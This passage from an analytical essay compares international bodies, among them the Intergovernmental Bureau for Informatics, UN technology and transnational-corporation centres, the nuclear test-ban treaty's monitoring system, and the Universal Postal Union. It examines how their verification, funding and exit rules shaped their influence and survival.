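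Pohle (2016), in *Information for All*, uses UNESCO's archives to trace what happened next. The convention required ten states to join before it took effect, and UNESCO needed ten years to find them. The Centre opened in 1961 and became operational in 1964. By then the United States and Britain were developing national computing centres and saw no advantage in paying for an international one. Many poorer countries could not afford the dues or did not yet see what they would gain. By the time the tenth state joined, the Centre's original purpose had almost disappeared.

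France and Spain left in disappointment. Between 1969 and 1974 the remaining members changed the organization's purpose to helping governments use computers and understand their effects on society. They also renamed it the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. France and Spain rejoined in 1973, but most members were developing countries.

The Bureau's powers were slight. Its amended convention, which Nicaragua's official journal printed as La Gaceta's *Convenio Constitutivo de la Oficina Intergubernamental para la Informática* (1981), allowed it to collect information, train people, give advice and recommend policies. It could not require anything of a member except dues. The rules on dues and departure, however, were strict:

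- A member that fell two years behind with its dues lost its vote, unless the other members excused it.
- A member that paid nothing for five years lost its membership automatically.
- A state could give notice of withdrawal only after three years as a member. It then had to wait another year and pay everything it owed, including dues for the year after the notice.

On paper, the Bureau's convention also sent disputes about its meaning to arbitration if the members could not settle them, and its notice period for withdrawal was four times as long as that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

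The Bureau's own description, *The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* (1985), lists technical missions, training seminars, pilot projects, a bibliographic database and two world conferences on cross-border data. *Informatics and Development* (Valantin and Arkin, 1985) adds studies of computer-assisted teaching and "reflection groups" on subjects such as the cultural effects of computing. The Bureau's description also credits its campaigns with making senior officials almost everywhere aware of computing and helping a good number of countries set up national computing bodies. Some of this is plausible, since the Bureau sent experts to help governments draft national plans. But computers were spreading quickly anyway, and officials in countries that never joined also became aware of them.

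The Bureau's high point was a conference it held with UNESCO in Torremolinos, Spain, in 1978. About 300 representatives of 78 countries attended, and the Bureau's membership then rose above 40. Passman, who ran the conference, thinks it helped dozens of countries adapt computing to their needs, and cites later consulting work in India and Tunisia as confirmation. But Pohle describes the conference's 44 recommendations as superficial compared with the research that went into them.

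### A new order for computing

The organizers had quarrelled throughout the preparations. The Bureau thought it was the only competent authority on computing, while UNESCO considered itself better able to cover the whole subject. Relations worsened after 1979, when the Bureau's director, Fermín Bernasconi, began to promote a "New International Informatics Order", modelled on the New International Economic Order. He wanted the Bureau to lead developing countries against Western dominance of the computer industry. In 1981 a Bureau meeting in Mexico produced a declaration that was meant to develop into a worldwide charter, but only 12 countries signed it.

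UNESCO had good reason to keep its distance from the Bureau. It was already in trouble with the United States over a similar campaign about news and broadcasting. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. The American government had also refused to work with the Bureau except through UNESCO. In 1983 UNESCO's members dropped plans for a second joint conference and chose to expand UNESCO's own computing work. The same year, the Bureau launched a more conciliatory programme to match poor countries' needs with rich countries' resources, but this did not win back its critics.

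In 1984 UNESCO appointed a committee to design an Intergovernmental Informatics Programme, which started in 1986. UNESCO presented it as a complement to the Bureau, but staff recognized internally that governments would be tempted to switch, because UNESCO's regular budget paid for the new programme while the Bureau charged separate dues. France gave notice to the Bureau in 1984, the same year that a French scientist, André Danzin, became president of UNESCO's committee. Spain and Italy followed, and gave large sums to the UNESCO programme. Some developing countries could not pay their dues. In 1987 the members voted to dissolve the Bureau, and it closed in April 1988.

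### Why 108 employees did not save the Bureau

The Bureau still had 108 employees when it closed, more than twice the number associated with long survival in Debre and Dijkstra's study, which includes it among the organizations that closed. France, Italy and Spain, the only industrialized members, had been paying nearly 90% of the budget. If each had paid 30% and 40 other members had shared the remaining 10%, those 40 would have had to pay four times as much to fill the gap left by one of the three. If all three had left, the 40 would have had to pay ten times as much.

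This dependence followed from a reasonable rule under which each member paid a basic sum plus an amount proportional to its UNESCO dues, with an adjustment for its level of development. Poor countries could afford to belong, but their dues alone could not keep the Bureau open.

The Bureau's large staff and debt may even have made a rescue harder. It owed $20 million, or about $185,000 for each employee. UNESCO would not or could not take on the staff or the debt, so it took over only the Bureau's tasks that its own programme did not already cover.

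The Bureau closed when it did because powerful members left. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan had never joined, so it had always depended on three middling economies. More legal powers would probably not have kept those three, since the Bureau's work was giving advice, and inspection or sanctions would have been of little use for that. The Bureau lacked a service that members could not get elsewhere. An airline needs its government to meet aviation standards to fly abroad, but a ministry that lost the Bureau's advice could turn to UNESCO, a computer company or another government.

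Computing had also changed twice. The spread of national computers in the 1960s nearly closed the original Centre, but a new mandate saved it. By the 1980s, microcomputers were cheap enough for small offices, and developing countries could buy them without an international plan. Passman says simply that the Bureau had "run out of momentum", but competition from UNESCO, which charged no extra dues, would have hurt even a livelier organization.

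The Bureau left little behind. A training centre it had founded in Madrid with the Spanish government continued until 1997, and UNESCO eventually merged its own informatics programme into the Information for All programme. UNESCO also received the Bureau's archives, but about 90% of them were forgotten until Pohle and UNESCO's chief archivist found them in a barred cellar room in 2010.

### The Vienna conference and the missing money

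Developing countries made their largest request for technology funding at the UN Conference on Science and Technology for Development in Vienna in August 1979. The Group of 77, their main alliance, wanted a fund of $2 billion by 1985 and $4 billion by 1990, with automatic contributions that didn't depend on donors' goodwill. Industrialized countries refused. The compromise was an interim fund of at least $250 million for 1980 and 1981, financed by voluntary contributions.

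Donors pledged roughly $40 million to the interim fund, about 16% of the agreed target and 2% of what the Group of 77 had wanted by 1985. A permanent financing system replaced the fund in 1982 but was no more successful at raising money from donors. At the end of 1986 the General Assembly turned that system into a small trust fund under the UN Development Programme.

The conference also led to an intergovernmental committee, open to every UN member, and to the Centre for Science and Technology for Development, which served the committee from New York. With so little money, the Centre mostly offered information. Its Advance Technology Alert System, which Valantin and Arkin describe, came from a recommendation in Vienna that somebody should identify new technologies early and judge whether they would help or harm developing countries. It had three parts:

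- a bulletin for policymakers, twice a year, with each issue on one technology, such as automation based on microelectronics
- a network linking institutions that forecast and assess technology
- studies and meetings for governments that wanted help.

Small countries needed the system because they could not afford their own forecasting offices. But a warning changes behaviour only if the recipient has the money and staff to act on it, and the fund had been responsible for providing both.

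No powerful member walked out in this case, because the Centre was an office of the UN Secretariat and a state can't resign from an office. Instead, the countries that mattered most didn't pay, and they faced no penalty for it. Contributions were voluntary, so the developing-country majority could vote for a funding target but could not make donors meet it. Donors to the ozone treaty's fund later accepted a stricter arrangement, partly because each refrigerator factory that stopped using CFCs also protected the ozone over their own countries. The Vienna fund offered donors no comparable benefit, and its purpose of strengthening science and technology in poor countries was so broad that it would have been hard to tell when a project had succeeded.

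Changed circumstances then led to the Centre's closure. The debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 left many developing countries short of money for laboratories, and they lost the Soviet bloc's support for their demands when the Cold War ended. In early 1992 a new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, merged several economic offices, including the Centre, into a single department. The science staff moved the following year to the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in Geneva.

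Also in 1992, the General Assembly replaced the open committee with a smaller Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which still exists. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects its members, now 43 states, and UNCTAD staff prepare its yearly meetings in Geneva. Since 2006 the Commission has reviewed progress on the promises governments made at the World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. In 2024 governments also asked it to set up a working group on data governance. The Commission has no fund and cannot make binding decisions. It mainly produces reports and draft resolutions, and it is hard to find a government that changed its policy because of them. It has lasted more than twice as long as the committee it replaced, probably because it costs little and threatens nobody.

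### The Centre on Transnational Corporations

The third body, the Centre on Transnational Corporations, grew out of a scandal over the American telecommunications company ITT, which interfered in Chilean politics in the early 1970s. President Salvador Allende complained about ITT to the General Assembly in December 1972. In 1974 the Economic and Social Council created the Centre, which opened in November 1975, and a Commission of government representatives to oversee it. The Centre researched multinational companies, advised developing countries on dealing with them, and supported negotiations on a code of conduct, which the Commission made its highest priority.

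Sauvant (2015) gives the fullest account of those negotiations in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*. Sauvant joined the Centre at the start and later ran its research, and the account draws largely on interviews with former staff and delegates. It is sympathetic to the Centre but also quotes opponents at length.

Developing countries wanted a code that regulated foreign companies and placed few limits on themselves, because they mostly received foreign investment and their own companies accounted for about 2% of the world's outward investment in the early 1980s. Industrialized countries were home to nearly all the multinationals and wanted rules for host governments, because nationalizations had peaked only a few years earlier. They also saw some value in a code that would make their companies look respectable.

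The socialist countries had few companies abroad and treated the talks largely as a chance to embarrass the West. Klaus Sahlgren, the Centre's first director, said they saw multinationals as "poisonous flowers on the dungheap of a dying capitalism". They insisted that the code exclude their own state-owned firms.

### Two-thirds of a code

A working group met 17 times between January 1977 and May 1982. Its Swedish chairman, Sten Niklasson, got past some difficulties by inviting key delegates to a remote castle in Sweden and keeping them there until they reached a compromise. When the group handed over its draft in 1982, delegates had fully agreed about two-thirds of its 71 provisions, including ones on taxation, consumer protection and respect for human rights. Niklasson thought that only five or six really hard problems remained. The main ones, apart from state-owned firms, were these:

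| Question | Developing countries' position | Industrialized countries' position |
|---|---|---|
| Which law protects a foreign company? | National law, as for local companies | International law as well, as a minimum standard |
| What does a government owe for property it nationalizes? | Adequate compensation, settled under national law | Prompt, adequate and effective compensation under international law |
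| Who hears a company's complaint against a government? | National courts | International arbitrators |
| Is the code binding? | Yes for companies, no for governments | No for companies, with strong protection for investors |

Countries also disagreed about enforcement. Developing countries wanted strong enforcement for the half of the code that dealt with companies and weak enforcement for the half that dealt with governments, and industrialized countries wanted the reverse. Neither side could strengthen enforcement of the half it favoured without strengthening enforcement of the other. Industrialized countries also feared that the Commission would become a tribunal that put their companies on trial.

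The delegates worked by consensus and, as is usual, treated nothing as agreed until everything was, so the two-thirds of the text they had settled had no effect. Their early progress was also less impressive than it looks, because they began with the rules for companies and at first did not seriously discuss investor protection or the code's legal status.

The Commission continued to meet in special sessions but made little progress after 1983. In 1985 a group of advisers from business, trade unions, universities and non-governmental organizations agreed on compromise wording, assuming that the code would be voluntary, but governments did not adopt it. In May 1990 the chairman, Miguel Marín-Bosch of Mexico, asked the Western delegates what wording they would accept on the open questions and put their suggestions, particularly the British and American ones, into his own draft. The drafting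 no longer mattered by then, since the United States and Britain still objected to a text that contained their own language.

### The critics' case

Sauvant quotes a 1987 paper by Juliana Geran Pilon for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, subtitled *How the UN Injures Poor Nations*. Pilon wrote that the code would "force Western companies to operate according to the New International Economic Order", which she described as a scheme for compulsory transfers from the West. She also objected to a "double standard" because the socialist countries wanted to exempt their state-owned firms, and she urged the United States "to cease participation in the CTC altogether".

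The complaint about the double standard was fair, but it applied more to the socialist delegations than to the Centre, whose research covered state-owned firms. The other charge is weaker, because most of the code's rules for companies went little further than guidelines the United States had accepted in 1976 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

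The American government later made a better argument. In March 1991 it sent its embassies a message calling the code "a relic of another era" that no longer reflected the investment policies of many developing countries. It wanted to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations", and told diplomats to approach officials responsible for investment rather than those responsible for UN affairs. This was shrewd, because an investment ministry trying to attract foreign factories had little reason to support a code that might discourage them.

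Developing countries' interests had changed. After 1982 many could no longer borrow easily and wanted foreign investment instead. East Asian countries had also shown that multinationals could open export markets. Of 1,641 changes that governments made to their investment rules during the 1990s, about 95% made conditions friendlier to foreign companies.

Meanwhile, industrialized countries had found another way to protect their companies abroad. Bilateral investment treaties usually let foreign investors take a government to binding arbitration, but impose no obligations on the companies. There were 131 of these treaties by 1980, 371 by the end of the 1980s and 1,862 by the end of the 1990s. A government that could protect its companies this way had no reason to accept rules for them in exchange.

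### Abolishing the Centre

The 1992 reorganization that absorbed the science Centre also abolished the Centre on Transnational Corporations. That July the chairman of the Commission, Farooq Sobhan of Bangladesh, consulted governments and found that neither side wanted to continue negotiating. The Economic and Social Council took note of this in 1993, which formally ended the talks after sixteen years.

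American hostility weakened the Centre without the United States having to withdraw formally. The Centre, like the UN Atomic Energy Commission, rested on a resolution rather than a treaty that gave it its own members and budget. The Secretary-General was therefore able to close it by administrative decision, whereas closing the Bureau for Informatics had required a special assembly and a vote of its members.

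The Centre had no powers over companies, and adopting the code would have given it few, because by the end most delegates expected a voluntary text. Changed circumstances probably did the most damage. The Centre's backers in 1974 were developing countries that feared multinationals, but by 1992 most of them were competing for their investment. Sauvant suggests that if there was ever a chance to agree on a code, it was in the late 1970s and the first two years of the 1980s. This is plausible because several important Western governments were then close to trade unions that wanted one. But those governments insisted on international law and arbitration, which Latin American countries had opposed for generations.

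The Centre's research outlasted the code. UNCTAD took over the staff in 1993 and still publishes the *World Investment Report*, the yearly survey the Centre started in 1991. It is now a standard source of figures on foreign investment, including for governments that wanted the Centre closed. The Centre's advisers also helped developing countries learn to negotiate with foreign companies. Sauvant thinks this made governments less afraid of multinationals. If so, the Centre helped remove the demand for its own code.

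### Codes that governments did adopt

Governments completed three narrower texts on multinational companies while the UN code was under discussion. Each took less than a year and a half to negotiate, and all three are voluntary. They differ in who may bring a complaint.

| Text | Adopted | Who can raise a case | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines for multinational companies | 1976 | Governments, trade unions and business, joined by other organizations in 2000 | 30 cases by the end of 1999, then around 300 from 2000 to 2013 |
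| International Labour Organization declaration on employment | 1977 | Governments, trade unions and employers | More than 50 requests by 1994, of which officials took up a handful |
| UNCTAD principles on anti-competitive practices | 1980 | Governments only | Mainly staff work, such as a model competition law |

Trade unions brought 19 of the OECD's first 30 cases, and governments brought 11. The first concerned Raytheon, an American company that had closed a Belgian subsidiary without giving its workers the notice and compensation that Belgian law required. The OECD committee could only explain what the guidelines meant, not rule on a company's conduct, but the publicity helped produce a settlement. Since 2000, unions and campaign groups have brought nearly all the cases to national offices that each participating government must set up.

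A union whose members have lost their jobs complains more readily than a government accuses a partner. The labour declaration shows that letting unions submit requests isn't enough, because a committee had to agree unanimously to accept a request, and many requests belonged under other labour treaties. The OECD also had an easier task than the UN, because its members had similar laws and already largely trusted one another's courts.

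These successes probably weakened the UN code. Trade unions in rich countries had been among its strongest supporters, and the OECD and labour texts met enough of their demands to reduce the pressure on their governments. Some of the code's subjects, including human rights, consumer protection and the environment, were later added to the OECD guidelines, where unions and campaign groups can use them.

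## Rules for joining and leaving: the nuclear test ban and the Universal Postal Union

Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and nearly every country has signed it, but it is still not in force because its conditions for taking effect have not been met. In 2018, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), which coordinates international mail. The union's rules gave members a year to settle the dispute, and they did.

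### Forty-four names on a list

The nuclear test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which adopts texts by consensus, so India was able to block it. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), published by the physicians' anti-nuclear campaign IPPNW, calls this an unusual ending to the negotiations.

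The test ban treaty will take effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 work of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted such a rule so that India, Pakistan and Israel could not keep the option of testing while others gave it up. India objected that other governments were trying to force it to join, and has never signed.

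Tonga signed and ratified the test ban treaty on 7 July 2026, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. That brought the total to 179 ratifications, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The treaty cannot enter into force without ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing.

| Position | States |
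|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval. In November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin revoked Russia's ratification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia gave the US failure to ratify as its reason. Russia kept its signature and still hosts monitoring stations. In a later declaration, published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, the treaty's supporters regretted the withdrawal of ratification "by one Annex 2 State" without naming Russia.

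A requirement that every state on a long list ratify is hard to meet, even if each state is likely to ratify. If each of the 44 listed states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. If any 40 of them were enough, the chance would be about 93%. The real decisions aren't independent, which probably makes ratification by all 44 even less likely. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and China is widely thought to be waiting for the United States, so each can present its delay as a response to another state's.

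The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states. It reached that number in October 1996 and was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no seat on the treaty's Executive Council, and its chemical firms would have faced trade restrictions. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April. A government that holds out against the test ban faces no such deadline, because that treaty can't take effect without its ratification.

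The list served a purpose, because a test ban without the nuclear powers would mostly have restrained countries that weren't testing. But the ozone treaty addressed the same worry without naming countries, by basing its threshold on a share of world consumption. If the test ban treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could only meet to discuss how to bring it into force sooner. They have held 14 of these conferences, and none had the power to waive the list.

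### The monitoring network

A Preparatory Commission in Vienna has been building the treaty's verification system since 1997. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations (about 91%) met the technical standard.

| Technology | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | What the stations detect |
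|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | 155 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive dust and, at some stations, gas |

Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through water with little loss. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but it takes days or weeks to drift to a station, and a well-sealed tunnel may trap it.

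The Commission had 325 staff at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them working on verification, and a budget of about $139 million, which members have frozen for 2026. The biological weapons treaty has a staff of four even though it is in force, so a treaty's legal status is a poor guide to its staff's capacity. Governments also benefit from the Commission's monitoring network in ways besides verification. For example, 22 countries have agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings. China has not ratified the test ban treaty, yet the Commission certified a new infrasound station there in 2025.

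Support is slipping, though. By the end of 2025, the Commission had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 95% a year earlier.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, which it carried out between 2006 and 2017. Seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another, which produces stronger waves along the surface. They can also estimate the size of the explosion. A common formula for hard rock is

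magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, which implies a yield of about 0.3 kilotons. The monitoring network was little more than half complete, but more than twenty stations recorded the test, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon. The largest test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, which implies roughly 160 kilotons, or ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. These yields are rough because the formula for converting magnitude to yield depends on the rock and the depth.

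North Korea was an easy case because it announced its tests. A state that wanted to hide one could set the bomb off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock by a factor of up to about 70. A one-kiloton explosion could then look like one of 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of about 3.1. The world has more than 100,000 earthquakes around that size every year, and mines also set off large blasts.

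### What has to wait for entry into force

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate doubtful signals, but no state can request one until the treaty takes effect. Any party could then ask for an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve it within four days. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could search up to 1,000 square kilometres. This right is weaker than the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

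Inspectors would look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gas, including argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so after six months less than 3% is left. If a suspicious event happens now, the best evidence will be gone long before the treaty takes effect.

The Commission can only practise inspections. It has 140 trained stand-in inspectors on its roster and another 96 in training. Its last full field exercise was in 2014. Sri Lanka was due to host the next one but pulled out in February 2025, and Namibia agreed to host it in 2026.

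There is also no Executive Council to demand an explanation, vote on a breach or recommend penalties, and states have no binding duty to send data from the stations on their soil. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test in northern Russia killed at least five people and briefly raised local radiation levels. Several Russian stations then stopped transmitting. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary, which was legally correct.

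### The quarrel over new tests

In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons to match other countries. His energy secretary soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press).

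Part of the dispute is over the word "explosion", which the treaty does not define. Article I, as printed in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The United States takes this to cover any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and has for years accused Russia of conducting such experiments. They can take place inside a steel vessel, and distant stations would not detect them.

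In February 2026 American officials made a more specific charge, that China had carried out a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan. The Commission's head, Robert Floyd, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for anyone to establish their cause from that data alone. By the formula above, magnitude 2.75 means about 5 tonnes of explosive, or up to nearly 400 tonnes if China had muffled the blast completely. Either a quarry blast or a weapons test could fall within that range. An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have established the cause.

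The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that even contemplating new tests was dangerous. In November Floyd warned of a "domino effect", according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. By then no government had openly resumed testing.

It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China earlier in 1996, so all five had stopped before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, without signing. The network probably discourages secret tests large enough for it to identify. But a government that tested openly underground would break no test ban in force. A signatory would breach only the general duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

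### A year's notice at the postal union

When someone mails a packet abroad, they pay their own country's post office. The post office in the destination country delivers the packet and charges the first one a fee, called terminal dues. The UPU's members set these fees jointly, and under a system that goes back to 1969, poorer countries paid less. That mattered little until online shopping brought large numbers of small packets from China. The US Postal Service was delivering them below cost, and Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, put the loss at about $500 million a year.

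In August 2018 Trump threatened unspecified action if the UPU did not change the fees. Members held a special congress the next month but reached no agreement. On 17 October the United States gave notice that it would leave. Under the union's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. According to the UPU, the notice came with an offer to stay if members found a solution on fees.

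The union's Council of Administration fast-tracked the subject that same month. It settled on three options in April 2019, and in June members voted by post to hold another congress, according to a UPU timeline. The congress met in Geneva on 24 September. Navarro told delegates he had spent the past 11 months "preparing for a possible seamless exit" but had also been working with the union's director on a fix, Siliconeer reported in *US demands dramatic reform of global postal union to avoid pull-out*.

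The United States preferred to let every country set its own fees immediately. Members rejected this by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) described the vote as closer than expected. Overnight, the United States, China and a group of European countries worked out a compromise, which about 30 countries then helped to amend, according to the American letter carriers' union NALC. Countries that import more than 75,000 tonnes of mail a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and others could follow from 2021, Supply Chain Dive (2019) reported. Members adopted the compromise by acclamation on 25 September, and the United States withdrew its notice to leave 22 days before it was due to take effect. China expected its fees to almost triple.

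An invented example shows why the threat to leave worked. Suppose the old fees cost the United States 500 a year. Leaving would end that cost but disrupt its mail, at a cost of 300, so the United States would gain 200 by leaving. The other members would lose the 500 they receive from the old fees and another 400 from the disruption, or 900 in total. Any deal in which they give up between 200 and 900 leaves both sides better off than an exit. Without the threat, they had no reason to give up anything, because they could outvote the United States.

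The notice period gave both sides a deadline and time to look for that deal before any disruption occurred. Its length also mattered, because with the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires, the United States would have left the UPU in January 2019, before the Council had chosen the options.

It also helped that the dispute was about money, so members could compromise on the amount and phase in the change, and that the member threatening to leave was one of the world's largest importers of mail. A small country that made the same threat would probably have won no concessions.

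### Three exits from UNESCO

American exits from UNESCO have brought much less. The United States left at the end of 1984, complaining of mismanagement. The agency reformed its management, according to IGCC's *Here We Go Again*, but the Americans stayed away until 2003. In 2011 members admitted Palestine, and American law forbids funding for UN bodies that do so. The United States stopped paying its share, about 22% of the budget, and lost its vote in 2013, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO*. Trump announced a second exit in 2017, effective at the end of 2018, and the United States rejoined under President Biden in 2023. The third exit, announced in July 2025, takes effect at the end of December 2026 (UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025)).

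UNESCO's notice period is at least as long as the postal union's, so the length of notice can't explain the difference. The main American grievance since 2011 has been Palestine's membership, and members can't partly admit a state or phase out its membership over five years.

UNESCO has also made itself harder to threaten. American money is now about 8% of its total budget, or $75 million in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. To replace a member that pays 22%, the others must pay 28% more. To replace one that pays 8%, they need only 9% more. (The comparison is rough, because the older share probably refers to dues and the newer one to all income.)

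### Sixty-six organizations at once

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 organizations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them all. For the UN bodies, many of which are offices with no membership to give up, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

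Several deal with science or technology, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, and a centre in Ukraine that has paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The list also includes the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which took over staff from two of the closed technology bodies.

None of the inspection or technical agencies in the earlier sections is on the list. The United States stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the chemical weapons organization, the test-ban commission, and the agencies for civil aviation, post, telecommunications, patents, shipping and weather. Four months earlier, the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) had set out a similar plan to pay all the dues owed to the atomic, chemical, aviation, telecommunications,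 postal, patent and shipping bodies, but none of the $270 million owed to the UN's regular budget. The most likely explanation is that American airlines, phone companies and inventors need the technical agencies every day, and that the inspectors monitor America's rivals.

Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations* suggested that the list was perhaps as much about appearances as about a real break, since Congress was backing billions more for the UN at the time. In August 2026 the administration told Congress it would pay the UN $725 million (Dragu, *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment*, 2026). The administration's budget proposals are more drastic than the list. For 2027 it requested $292 million for dues to international organizations, a 79% cut, which would cover only seven of them, including the IAEA and the aviation organization (USGLC,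 *Proposed Cuts to Diplomacy and International Assistance Out of Step*, 2026). Congress had rejected similar cuts for 2026.

Complying with the rules does not guarantee funding either. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported limits on funding for two weapons inspection agencies that the State Department itself considers valuable.

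### How hard should it be to leave?

The table gives the exit terms in the texts of the main treaties discussed so far.

| Treaty | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Must tell the Security Council which "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Same |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Same |
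| Test-ban treaty (once in force) | 6 months | Same |
| IAEA Statute | None | Must pay dues for the year of leaving |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years of being bound by the first limits |
| Chicago Convention on aviation | 1 year | None today |
| Universal Postal Union | 1 year | None |
| UNESCO | Until 31 December of the following year | Must pay dues until then |

Weapons treaties have some of the shortest notice periods for withdrawal, although a sudden exit from them is the most dangerous. Governments would not give up a weapon if they had to wait long to get it back once a neighbour threatened them. In exchange for short notice, they accepted a duty to give reasons for leaving, which is easy to meet, as North Korea's exit from the NPT showed.

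The case for easy exit is that it brings in more states and lets them promise more. Suppose a government expects a treaty to bring it a gain of 10, but sees a one-in-five chance that circumstances will change and membership will cost it 12 a year for five years. If it can't leave, its expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4, and it stays out. If it can leave with a year's notice, the worst loss is 12, the expected result is +5.6, and it joins. With three months' notice, the expected result is +7.4. The government would still join with any notice period shorter than three years and four months, so requiring a year's notice deters few states.

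The main argument for making exit hard is that it makes threats to leave less credible. In the postal example, if leaving had cost the United States 600 instead of 300, nobody would have believed its threat. But the old fees would then have survived, even though the American complaint about them was reasonable. Hard exit protects bad rules as well as good ones, and it constrains the largest members least because they can hurt an organization without leaving it.

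About a year's notice before leaving looks like the best compromise for bodies that provide a service. For weapons treaties, the test ban's six months would be better than three, though a frightened government would resist a much longer period.

A treaty's exit terms also don't bind anyone until it is in force. Russia did not have to give notice when it revoked its ratification of the test ban in 2023. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the Security Council.

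## What the cases share, and how far design explains the difference

The table compares the main bodies discussed so far by their design and their influence.

| Body | Verification | Enforcement | Dispute settlement | Staff | Exit terms | Observed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors, seals, cameras | Security Council, with veto | Board votes on breaches | About 2,500, of whom 848 do safeguards | 3 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Exposed false declarations; could not stop North Korea |
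| Chemical weapons ban | Inspectors | Lost votes; trade limits on outsiders | Members vote on breaches | 471 posts | 90 days | All declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Biological weapons ban | None | Security Council, with veto | Consultations | 4 | 3 months | Little use by states; a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports; outside scientists | Trade bans; withheld aid | Non-compliance committee | About 20 | 1 year, after 4 years | 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances gone |
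| Civil aviation (ICAO) | Audits of governments | Other states restrict flights | Council as tribunal | 114 auditors, many on loan | 1 year | Several governments rebuilt their regulators |
| Nuclear test ban | 293 certified stations | None until in force | None until in force | 325 | 6 months once in force | Detected six tests; effect on restraint unclear |
| Bureau for Informatics | None | Lost vote for unpaid dues | Arbitration | 108 | 1 year, after 3 years | Slight; closed 1988 |
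| Two UN centres (technology, transnational companies) | None | None | None | UN Secretariat staff | No members to leave | Mostly research and advice; abolished 1992 |

Eight bodies are too few for statistical analysis. If each of five features were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight bodies could show at most eight of them. Any pattern has to be checked against each body's history.

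### The features one by one

**Verification.** The three bodies that send people to make on-site checks have all changed what some governments did. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern least well, since it has no inspectors but the best record in the table. Outside scientists and auditors did much of the checking instead.

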